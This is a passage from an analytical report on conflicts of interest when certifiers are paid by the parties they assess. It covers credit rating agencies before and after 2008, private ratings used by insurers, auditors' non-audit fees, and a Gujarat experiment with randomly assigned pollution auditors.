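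A simpler comparison in a larger sample supports the same conclusion. Moody's left 33% of the average deal below AAA, but only 26% for deals from its top tenth of clients, even though the loans behind those deals were, if anything, slightly worse.

Causation could still run the other way, with a bank sending more deals to an agency because that agency already rated its type of loan generously. The agency would then be less at fault, but banks would still be rewarding leniency with fees.

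Griffin and colleagues report that He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that large issuers of American mortgage securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. Investors demanded higher yields on these securities from the start, unlike the buyers of CDOs, so they had noticed at least some of the extra risk.

### Could the models simply have been wrong?

The agencies admit that they underestimated how strongly mortgage defaults would be correlated, but say that they based their assumptions on past data and did not change them to please clients. Such a mistake can badly damage a CDO. Suppose a CDO holds 100 equal mortgage tranches, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its AAA investors start to lose money when more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 50 million. Moody's allowed for correlation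 by treating a pool as though it held a smaller number of independent assets. If the 100 tranches behave like 10 independent ones, the chance rises to 1.2%, which is far too high for AAA. If they all survive or fail together, it is 5%.

Mortgage tranches were more likely to fail together than the agencies assumed. A tranche that bears losses between 5% and 8% of its pool is worthless once losses reach 8%, and a national fall in house prices can push hundreds of pools past that point at once. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that about 75% of the assets in the mortgage CDOs they studied came from 2005 and 2006. By September 2008, market indexes for A-rated and BBB-rated home equity securities issued around 2006 and 2007 stood between 5 and 22 cents on the dollar.

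The agencies also had little experience to learn from. Annual CDO issuance more than tripled between 2004 and 2006, to $552 billion, so much of the market had never been through a housing slump. The agencies based their AAA standards on default rates for corporate bonds, which had a much longer record.

The banks' own losses suggest that much of the error was sincere. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34 billion on mortgage-related CDOs and Merrill Lynch $26 billion. Some of their traders may have earned bonuses on deals they distrusted, but it's hard to believe that the banks would knowingly have kept so much bad debt.

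The risk was foreseeable, though. Industry experts were warning in January 2003 that the models might underestimate how strongly an economic shock would link defaults. Either agency could also have seen how uncertain its assumptions were by looking at the large disagreements between Moody's and S&P over the same assets.

### How much of the collapse was due to the payer conflict?

A mistake in the model can't explain why S&P went beyond the model's output in 84% of deals, why its two departments used different assumptions in the same model, or why one bank got better ratings from the agencies to which it gave more business. Only the last finding directly involves revenue, but together the three make a purely innocent explanation very unlikely.

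It is much less clear that these favours caused the collapse. The figures that Griffin and Tang report for different types of CDO suggest that the type of debt mattered far more than the size of S&P's adjustment:

| What the CDO held | Adjustment (percentage points of the deal) | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 10.4 | 24% |
| Corporate loans | 16.0 | 30% |
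| Mostly mortgage securities | 8.1 | 79% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 | 63% |

CDOs of corporate loans received twice the adjustment of mortgage CDOs, but far fewer of their AAA tranches had been downgraded by mid-2009. In one of Griffin and Tang's regressions, an adjustment of average size was associated with about 0.6 notches of extra downgrading, compared with about 11 notches for holding mostly mortgage securities instead of corporate bonds.

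In the average mortgage CDO, 80% of the deal was rated AAA, compared with about 69% without the adjustment and the looser default standard. If the pool lost half its value, AAA investors would lose an amount equal to 30% of the deal, and the extra 11 points would account for a little over a third of that loss. If the pool lost 80%, which is closer to what market prices implied in late 2008, the extra points would account for less than a fifth of AAA investors' losses. The remaining losses would have occurred even if S&P had followed its model and published standards exactly.

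These fractions would be too high if some of the adjustments reflected honest judgement, but too low if the payer conflict also affected the models, which seems likely. Until December 2005, S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia Securities called the assumption implausible and said it was no surprise that S&P dominated that part of the market. When S&P updated its criteria, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, and 14 of those deals were rated only by S&P.

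S&P may have chosen the assumption in good faith. Even so, being paid by issuers could have helped honest errors survive. An agency soon has reason to look for an error that makes its ratings too strict, because it loses clients, but it may not look for one that makes them too generous and brings in clients until the defaults arrive. None of these studies measures how much of the remaining loss arose this way.

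## Did rating inflation stop after the 2008 crisis?

After the mortgage ratings collapsed, regulators and prosecutors in the United States and Europe changed many of the rules for rating agencies but kept the main arrangement, in which issuers pay for most public ratings. Researchers have since found signs that agencies rate ordinary company loans favorably to please issuers. The newest concern is private ratings that insurers use to determine how much capital they must hold.

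### What changed for the agencies

- In June 2008 S&P, Moody's and Fitch agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge banks for reviewing a mortgage security whether or not the bank went on to buy the rating. They also agreed to disclose which deals banks had brought to them.
- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the crisis, added requirements on internal controls, conflicts of interest, governance and the disclosure of past performance, as the SEC (2026) summarises them in a recent order. Later SEC rules bar staff who sell ratings from helping to set them.
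- Since 2013, European Union law has made issuers of some repackaged securities change agency after four years. Issuers of structured products must hire at least two agencies, and agencies must disclose the deals they were asked to look at, including those they never rated.
- S&P paid $1.375 billion in February 2015, and Moody's $864 million in January 2017, to settle US government claims over their ratings before the crisis. Both acknowledged that they had not followed their own standards.

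The New York agreement combined upfront fees with disclosure, which is roughly what is needed to stop ratings shopping in Bolton and colleagues' model. But it covered only residential mortgage securities, and after 2008 banks almost stopped issuing the kind that needed ratings, so the agreement was never properly tested.

Senator Al Franken proposed to go further by having a public board pick the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. The issuer would still pay but could no longer choose the agency. The Senate voted for this in May 2010, but in the final act Congress told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its report in December 2012 and never set up the board.

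### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied a market in which each downgrade has a known price. Many large companies borrow from banks under contracts that tie the interest rate to the company's credit rating. Walt Disney's $2.25 billion credit line of February 2005 used this scale, measured from LIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks:

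| Disney's rating | Interest above LIBOR (percentage points) | Extra yearly cost of falling from the band above, if Disney borrowed the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| AA- or better | 0.115 | |
| A+ or A | 0.130 | $337,500 |
| A- | 0.140 | $225,000 |
| BBB range | 0.175 | $787,500 |
| Lowest band | 0.300 | $2.8 million |

A downgrade from A+ to A cost Disney nothing, while one from A to A- cost it up to $225,000 a year. An agency that ignores what a downgrade costs its client should be as likely to make the second downgrade as the first, after adjusting for the usual difference in downgrade rates between A+ and A companies.

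Herpfer and Maturana tested this on 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. They compared each borrower with itself, across its loans and over time, and controlled for its current rating, its finances and the state of the economy. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.57% chance of a downgrade. When a downgrade would have raised the borrower's interest rate by about 0.12 percentage points more (one standard deviation), the chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of 26%. Over a year, that means a risk of about 7.4% instead of about 10%.

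Companies with private reasons to expect good years might negotiate steeper scales, and those companies would deserve fewer downgrades. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared different quarters of the same loan, because the bank and the borrower fix the scale when they sign. The estimate rose to 1.43 percentage points but was less precise. The main result also held when they left out the first two years of each loan, when managers' inside information should matter most.

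Two findings count against another possible explanation, that companies facing expensive downgrades hide bad news better. Commodity prices fell by half between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, and everyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble. The agencies' downgrades in those industries still fell mainly on the companies for which a downgrade was cheap. There were only 16 such downgrades, so this is weak evidence by itself. Loans whose interest depends on accounting ratios provide stronger evidence. How steeply the interest on those loans rose as the ratios worsened had no link with downgrades, as one would expect if agencies were responding to the cost that their own decision would impose.

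The agencies were also more reluctant to downgrade when their rating alone determined the interest rate. In the main comparisons, they were more reluctant to downgrade clients that borrowed more, which are likely to bring an agency more business. Downgrades came about 155 days later for each standard deviation of extra cost.

The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem, since they charged a margin about 6% higher when the scale was one standard deviation steeper. They also tended to sell loans with steeper scales sooner, to buyers such as mutual funds that appear to have demanded less compensation. The evidence that these buyers overpaid is tentative because Herpfer and Maturana could follow only 75 loans after sale.

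### Stricter ratings and lasting favours

Herpfer and Maturana found much the same pattern in every year from 2001 to 2016. It did not weaken after the crisis or after S&P's settlement. Their data end less than two years after that settlement, and before Moody's reached its own. Downgrades are also rare, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, eight years of public criticism after 2008 did not visibly change how the agencies treated these clients.

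Other evidence suggests that agencies became more cautious. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that corporate bond ratings were lower after the act, other things equal. The agencies also gave more false warnings (low ratings for companies that did not default), and investors learned less from their downgrades. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies were protecting their reputations rather than rating more accurately.

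The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Dimitrov and colleagues measured how strict ratings were overall. Herpfer and Maturana compared clients within the same quarter, which removes any change that affects all clients alike. An agency could become twice as willing to downgrade every client and still be more lenient with those a downgrade would cost the most. A reform that makes agencies nervous may therefore lower the average rating without removing the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies they rate.

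### What clients paid agencies in India

Herpfer and Maturana knew what a downgrade would cost the client, but not what the client paid the agency. Agencies usually keep such payments secret, but since 2010 India's securities regulator has required them to disclose what share of each issuer's payments is for services other than ratings, such as consulting and risk management. Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies, of which 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them. S&P's parent company owned 67% of the largest Indian agency, and Moody's owned half of another.

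Companies that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches better than other companies in their industry. But large, sound companies earn better ratings and may also need more advice, so Baghai and Becker compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year, an approach similar to Efing and Hau's. Agencies that sold the company other services gave it ratings about 0.3 notches better than those that didn't, a tenth of the raw gap. Where the fee amounts were known, a one standard deviation increase in fees for other services was associated with a rating 0.24 notches better.

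Over the next year, the default rate of the companies the agencies had advised was about one percentage point higher than that of others with the same grade, compared with an average of 3.8% for the whole sample. This suggests that the agencies had not simply learned something reassuring while advising them. The evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings because it has to compare different companies. Baghai and Becker also did not show that defaults rose with the amount paid.

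Companies, like the banks in Efing and Hau's study, may have taken their extra business to agencies that were already lenient, though Baghai and Becker consider this implausible.

### Private ratings for insurers

Many companies now borrow directly from investment funds and insurers, in a market known as private credit. Ratings in this market are often private too, meaning the agency sends them to the client but does not publish them. Drexler and Polacek (2026) report in *Market Knows Best* that US life insurers held $478 billion of bonds with private ratings in 2025, about ten times as much as in the late 2010s. These bonds make up 12% of life insurers' portfolios on average, and 24% at Athene, which the investment firm Apollo owns, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*

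Drexler and Polacek, like Fazeli, argue that insurers want high grades even when investors pay for the ratings. Until 2021, American insurance regulators sorted bonds into six broad risk categories, so an insurer needed the same capital for an A- bond as for an AAA one. Regulators then moved to 20 categories. Insurers that held the riskier bonds within each old category stood to lose most from the change, and they increased their use of private ratings more than other insurers did. If insurers had mainly wanted confidentiality, the new capital rules should have made little difference to their use of private ratings.

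Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than similar publicly rated bonds with the same rating. This is roughly the gap between A- and BBB-, or three notches, and press reports have repeated that figure as a measure of inflation. It overstates inflation because buyers also demand extra yield for bonds that are hard to resell, while a rating is only supposed to measure the risk of default. Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds had a default rate 0.5 percentage points higher, which they equate to about one notch, though this estimate is based on only 64 defaults among the privately rated bonds.

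*Rating Without Market Discipline*, a 2026 study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, gives a larger figure. It is based on write-downs, which insurers must record when they no longer expect a loss to be temporary. According to Swedroe's summary in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be written down within a year as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Li and colleagues equate this to a difference of 2.5 to 3.3 notches.

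Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) published a rebuttal for KBRA, an agency that sells private ratings. They point out that a write-down is not a default and that the study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as a multimillion-dollar one. They also note that the evidence is strongest for bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. These are fair objections to the size of the estimate. Their other main argument is that correcting the ratings would require only about $4 billion more capital, or 0.5% of what the industry has. That is a good reason not to expect insurers to collapse, but it doesn't show whether the ratings are inflated.

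The two studies also differ on where the inflation is. Drexler and Polacek found it in the safer half of their sample and saw no clear difference in defaults among riskier bonds, while Li and colleagues found the largest gap among the riskier ones. Both studies suggest that private ratings are too generous overall, but because there were so few defaults and the results differ so much, one notch seems a safer working estimate than three.

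The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the US states coordinate insurance regulation, has an office that grades some bonds itself. According to a press article reproduced in a consultation response on the website of ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, the NAIC found that private ratings from smaller agencies were about three notches higher than the office's own grades, and those from larger agencies were about two notches higher.

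These gaps may partly reflect ratings shopping, because insurers probably switch from the office's grade to a private rating mainly when they expect a better grade. An earlier version of the comparison followed bonds that had made this switch, 109 of them in 2023 (ThinkAdvisor, *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders*, 2024). In May 2025 the NAIC withdrew its latest report for further editing, saying that people could misconstrue or misuse the information (NAIC, 2025).

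The regulators nevertheless gave themselves the power to challenge a rating, starting in January 2026. According to the NAIC, its office asks for documents, does its own full analysis and discusses it with the insurer. The office can ask for the rating to be set aside only if its own grade differs by at least three notches. This should catch the worst cases, but not an agency that consistently rates one or two notches too high.

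### The scrutiny of Egan-Jones

Egan-Jones, whose investor-paid ratings researchers once used as a benchmark for S&P's, is now one of the three agencies that supply most of life insurers' private ratings. It issued more than 3,200 of them in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, a Swedish news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. That is about one rating per analyst every two working days. Sean Egan, the founder, attributes this output to investment in technology, including AI.

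In late 2025 the SEC was investigating whether Egan-Jones and some of its executives had let commercial interests influence ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025). Michael Brawer, the firm's former chief risk officer, alleges that its analysts came under pressure to change ratings to win clients. He has sued over his dismissal, and Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025) reports that the firm denies his allegations.

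An agency registered with the SEC may not issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because it expected an insurer to pass that limit in 2025, when the insurer wanted a large batch of extra ratings by the end of the year. The SEC refused in March 2026. It had granted exemptions to KBRA and another agency while they were building up their business, but their ratings were public. Egan-Jones typically shows its private ratings only to the client, so outsiders have little chance of spotting one that favours the client.

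In a separate order on the same day, the SEC (2026) questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to produce ratings consistently "with integrity". The firm wanted to resume official ratings of asset-backed and government securities, which it had lost the right to issue in 2013. The SEC later turned the firm down. Egan-Jones then hired a former SEC official to oversee its ratings (Jarvis, 2026).

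Egan-Jones (2026) argues that it is independent because its income comes mainly from investors rather than issuers. But this doesn't prevent inflated ratings when the investor is an insurer that wants to hold less capital. Egan also told Alternative Credit Investor (*Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability*, 2026) that when the two biggest agencies change a rating, they move closer to his firm's rating about 85% of the time. However, he was describing uncommissioned ratings of large public companies, where the firm had no client to please and anyone could check its work.

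Realtid reports that three large investment firms, Blue Owl, Carlyle and Apollo, have stated in fund documents that they do not accept Egan-Jones's ratings. Insurance regulators still recognise every agency registered with the SEC, but they are drafting a system for vetting the agencies. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that the regulators hope to adopt it before the end of 2026.

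## Do company auditors go easier on clients who pay them more?

Researchers could compare S&P with Egan-Jones because issuers paid S&P and investors paid Egan-Jones. They can't make the same comparison in company auditing, because every audited company pays its own auditor. They can only test whether auditors are more lenient with the clients who pay them more. If all auditors were slightly too lenient with all their clients, these tests would not detect it.

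### What an auditor certifies

A company's managers prepare its accounts. An auditor checks the accounts against the company's records and publishes an opinion on whether they contain serious errors. Most opinions are clean, but an auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one if it finds a serious error that the managers won't correct, or if it can't get the evidence it needs. It must also warn readers if it seriously doubts that the company can survive the next year. This warning, called a going-concern opinion, can frighten off lenders, so clients have good reason to resist it.

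At most large listed companies, the board's audit committee oversees the choice of auditor and the fee. Its members are supposed to act for the shareholders. But the company pays the fee, and the auditor works with its managers day to day.

An auditor that loses a client can lose more than one year's fee. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) explains this with a model Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. A new auditor has to learn the client's business, and it charges less for the first audit than the work costs. Suppose it loses $200,000 in the first year and earns $100,000 in each later year. It then needs two more years to break even, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to leave before then.

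Audit firms also sell their clients non-audit services, such as tax advice and consulting, which have higher profit margins than audits. An auditor that sells these services has more to lose, but it also learns about the client's business by providing them. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of serious errors and reports 90% of those it finds, so that readers learn of 72%. If consulting work leads it to find 90% of errors but report only 80% of those, readers still learn of 72%. A study of published accounts would find no change, even though the auditor now conceals 20% of the errors it finds instead of 10%.

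### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about as much from other work for Enron as from the audit, according to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). It quotes a 2005 paper by DeFond and Francis that gives the amount as $26 million.

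Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began its inquiry. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

The case shows that a valuable reputation does not always keep an auditor strict. It doesn't show that consulting fees were to blame, and DeFond and Francis saw "no evidence whatsoever" that they were. Andersen might have approved the same accounts to keep the audit fee alone, or through bad judgement. To blame the consulting fees, one would need to compare how often auditors with and without similar fees approved false accounts elsewhere. Investors don't seem to have blamed the fees at the time. A 2002 study by Chaney and Philipich, listed by Quick and colleagues, found that among Andersen's other clients, the scandal hurt the share prices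 of those paying high non-audit fees no more than the rest.

### Do consulting fees buy leniency?

According to the meta-analysis, the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed Enron, relied on a 2002 study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson. It found that companies paying more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals that raise profits.

Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it generates. They arise, for example, when accountants count a sale before the customer pays. Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million but generates only $6 million in cash, so its accruals are $4 million. If a statistical model based on the company's sales and equipment predicts accruals of $3 million, researchers call the remaining $1 million discretionary. They treat it as a sign that the managers chose flattering estimates and the auditor let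 them.

At least three later papers challenged the finding. The accounting scholar Jere Francis suspected that politics played a part in their publication, because leading journals rarely publish replications or null results and the profession had disliked the original study.

The meta-analysis pooled 42 studies and found a correlation of 0.02 between non-audit fees and poorer financial reporting, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.014 to 0.026. If companies were divided evenly into high and low payers, and their accounts evenly into better and worse, a correlation of 0.02 would mean that 51% of the high payers had worse accounts, compared with 49% of the low payers. The narrow interval is valid only if all the studies measured the same effect, and the paper's own test strongly rejected that assumption.

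The correlation was 0.011 for discretionary accruals alone, with an interval that just includes zero, and 0.033 for going-concern opinions. Most of the studies measured the share of a client's fees that came from non-audit work, but an auditor afraid of losing a client should care about total fees. When the meta-analysis used total fees instead, the correlation fell to 0.009 and was not statistically significant.

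The clearest result, a correlation of 0.04, was that share prices responded less to reported profits when the company paid its auditor high non-audit fees. Investors may have noticed something that accounting measures miss, but *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that they overreacted.

Going-concern opinions are a more direct test than accruals because the auditor decides whether to issue them. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) used fees for 2000, the first that US companies had to disclose. It found no significant link between going-concern opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees, even after allowing for the possibility that fees and opinions affect each other.

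Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of this question. Ten found no link, four found fewer warnings where non-audit fees were higher, and in the other five the result depended on the type of service, auditor, client or period. If fees had no effect, about as many studies should have found more warnings as found fewer, just by chance, but none found more warnings overall. That suggests a small real effect, which many of the samples may have been too small to detect.

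Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean worse audits, though. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, examined 1,791 Australian companies in financial trouble between 2004 and 2013. As non-audit fees rose, auditors gave fewer going-concern opinions, but the opinions were more accurate.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 struggling companies will fail. Auditors who do no consulting warn about 300 companies, including 60 of those that fail, so they raise 240 false alarms and miss 40 failures. Auditors who do a lot of consulting warn about 260, including 65 of those that fail, so they raise 195 false alarms and miss 35 failures. Auditors who were protecting their clients would miss more failures. Geiger and colleagues found that both kinds of mistake became rarer as fees rose, which supports the audit firms'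 claim that consulting teaches them about the client. The consulting may also have rescued some clients, which would make the absence of a warning look right.

### Do auditors favour their most important clients?

Almost any single client brings in only a small share of a large audit firm's fees, but it may bring in a large share of the fees earned by the partner in charge. Australian partners sign their audit reports by name, so researchers can work out how much of a partner's fee income comes from each listed client.

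Krishnan and Hossain (2017), in *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?*, studied whether audit partners went easier on clients that supplied more of their fees from 2003 to 2015. Their sample for going-concern opinions has 11,565 observations, each covering one struggling company in one year, and 26% of them received a warning. More important clients were more likely to receive one. The estimated difference between a client that supplies all of a partner's fees and one that supplies none is roughly 6.8 percentage points. The average client in this sample supplied 21%, which made it about 1.4 points more likely to receive a warning than a client that supplied none. More important clients also had smaller discretionary accruals.

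Both results came from smaller audit firms. Among the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), a client's importance made no significant difference.

This may not show that partners stand up to their most important clients. Before any adjustment, these clients received fewer warnings than others, probably because they tend to be larger and healthier. They received more only after Krishnan and Hossain controlled for such differences. Fees can also rise because a client is in trouble and needs more audit work. Geiger and colleagues note that most studies find higher audit fees where auditors issue going-concern opinions. A company nearing bankruptcy would then supply more of its partner's income and also receive a warning, even if the partner was no tougher on important clients than on others.

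In the same regressions, though, a larger share of fees from non-audit work was associated with laxer audits, with fewer going-concern opinions and larger accruals. A later study by Coulton, Hossain and Wang of 2,939 listed companies from 2003 to 2017 again found stricter audits for important clients, but no harm from non-audit fees, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?* The two samples largely overlap, so the later study isn't independent confirmation. Coulton also concedes that its measures of audit quality are noisy.

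Hossain, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Networked Clients' Economic Importance on Audit Quality*, avoided part of the problem with fees by measuring how much an audit partner earned from other companies linked to a client. Companies were linked if they shared both the partner and a member of their audit committees. If the partner quarrels with one company, that member may recommend replacing the partner at the others too. The more the partner earned from the linked companies, the less likely the client was to receive a first-time going-concern opinion and the larger its discretionary accruals were.

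The linked companies' fees are only weakly related to how hard the original company is to audit, so extra work on a troubled client can't easily explain this result. The linked companies are also unlikely to sue over another company's audit, so their fees give the partner more to lose by being strict without adding to the legal risk of being lenient. This is probably the best evidence that fees themselves can make auditors lenient, although few partners are in this position.

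### Why auditors look less biased than rating agencies

Auditors generally depend less on any one client than the agencies that rated mortgage securities did. In Krishnan and Hossain's sample, the median client paid 9% of its audit partner's fees from listed companies and 1.6% of its audit office's. Moody's, by contrast, got most of its structured-finance deals from a tenth of its clients.

Auditors also have more to lose than rating agencies if they give a wrong opinion. Shareholders can sue over a false audit opinion, and lawsuits over large clients tend to be larger. Andersen lost its whole business within a year of Enron's collapse, while S&P and Moody's paid settlements and stayed in business. Krishnan and Hossain describe research by Chen and co-authors on China, where auditors were less likely to qualify their opinions on important clients between 1995 and 2000, but more likely to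 do so after the country reformed its institutions in 2001. In Taiwan, Chi and co-authors found that partners at smaller audit firms favoured important clients and partners at the largest firms did not. Both results are consistent with auditors behaving better when they have more to lose, though the periods and firms also differed in other ways.

Monitoring by the client's own board and owners may also help. One American study listed by Quick and colleagues found that buying tax services from the auditor was associated with more manipulation of tax expenses at companies with weak audit committees, and less at companies with effective ones. Another found that non-audit fees were associated with lower-quality accruals where large investment institutions held few of the shares, and higher-quality accruals where they held many. An average across all companies would hide these differences.

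Auditors may also be more biased than they look, because the measures are poor. In Krishnan and Hossain's data, discretionary accruals averaged 10.2% of a company's assets in absolute size. Managers can hardly have manipulated profits by that much in a typical year, so much of the figure must be model error. This noise shrinks correlations. If accruals had a correlation of only 0.3 with an auditor's actual leniency, an observed correlation of 0.02 between fees and accruals would imply a true correlation of about 0.07 between fees and leniency. If accruals had a correlation of only 0.1 with leniency, the true correlation would be 0.2, which is no longer trivial.

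Going-concern opinions have other weaknesses. They apply only to companies in trouble, and a warning can cause the failure it predicts. Quick and colleagues report that auditors and investors regard restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, as the best public sign of a bad audit. But restatements are rare (the meta-analysis cites an official count of 919 in the United States between January 1997 and June 2002), and researchers can count only the errors that somebody discovered.

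Restatements do suggest that the type of service matters. In a 2004 American study by Kinney and co-authors, companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated their accounts less often, while those that bought services they did not specify restated more often. The study found no link between restatements and buying internal audit work or the design of financial computer systems.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

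Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, before researchers had settled whether auditors go easier on clients who pay them more. The act bars auditors from selling nine broad types of non-audit service to the companies they audit, and requires the audit committee to approve other services in advance. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects it and can punish them. Partners must hand over a client after a set period, but the company still chooses the audit firm and pays it. The European Union went further in 2014 and capped non-audit fees at 70% of the average audit fee over three years.

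Several studies that Quick and colleagues list suggest that the link between fees and poor accounts weakened after the act. Mande and Son (2015) found that the association between fees and discretionary accruals shrank or disappeared. Causholli and co-authors (2014) found that before the act, clients who later bought more services from their auditors had worse accruals, as though the auditors had been trying to win new business. They did not find this pattern after the act.

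The ban may not have caused the improvement. Lennox (2016) found that companies bought fewer tax services from their auditors after the new restrictions, but errors in their accounts did not become less common. The PCAOB's inspections began in the same period, and audit firms had just seen Andersen collapse, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the ban's effect from the effects of these events.

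The evidence on going-concern warnings doesn't show the same improvement after the act. Geiger and colleagues report that studies of fees in 2000 found no link between non-audit fees and these warnings, but that Blay and Geiger found fewer warnings for clients with high non-audit fees in 2004 to 2006, after the act. Another study, of companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, found no link.

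### American audit oversight in 2026

If inspection is part of the reason auditors seem stricter than rating agencies, the inspectors' independence and resources matter. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies and brokers. Companies that dislike an inspection can't withhold the levy, so the PCAOB doesn't have the conflict of interest that auditors have with paying clients. But the SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget, and cut it by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The board has since approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval.

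In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman of the PCAOB. He had spent forty years at EY, where he led audits or other work for several of its largest clients (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). Under him, the board intends to focus its inspections more on audit firms' own quality-control systems (PCAOB, *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

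Enforcement actions fell in 2025. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, writes that the board will aim future cases at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That makes sense for a smaller budget, but going easy on a client usually causes no visible damage unless the company later gets into trouble.

The SEC may take over some of this work. In March 2026 it advertised for managers to run a new group that will investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the SEC could replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. Unlike the PCAOB, the SEC doesn't have to keep its cases confidential until they end, which gives audit firms less reason to drag them out.

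In May 2026, the SEC also proposed exempting more companies from one part of the audit, the auditor's report on the internal controls meant to prevent errors and fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley requires this report for larger companies. Under the proposal, about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Many smaller companies are already exempt, and the 81% account for only about 6.5% of the value of publicly traded shares.

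## What happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor?

In Gujarat, researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed an audit scheme so that a random half of the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. In South Korea, a regulator picks the auditor for some companies, but the companies still pay.

### Audits that cost less than the tests

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were not keeping pollution down. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm each year. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

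The scheme already had formal safeguards, according to Duflo and colleagues. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and its reports on other plants could become void. But the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Auditors therefore had little reason to expect anyone to catch an inaccurate report.

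Low audit prices suggest that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Under the old rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking the samples properly and having a laboratory analyse them cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type.

### The experiment

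The 473 plants in the experiment were around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
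- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay or go to the regulator. The researchers could therefore see how accurate ordinary audits were. Their estimates for all pollutants together imply the following:

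| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

Under the old rules, then, about 29% of audit readings were false passes, meaning that the auditor reported a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Only 44% of readings were really over the limit, so ordinary audits hid about two-thirds of all violations. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, and audits then hid roughly one violation in seven. (These are net figures. If auditors also reported some clean readings as violations, they hid slightly more.)

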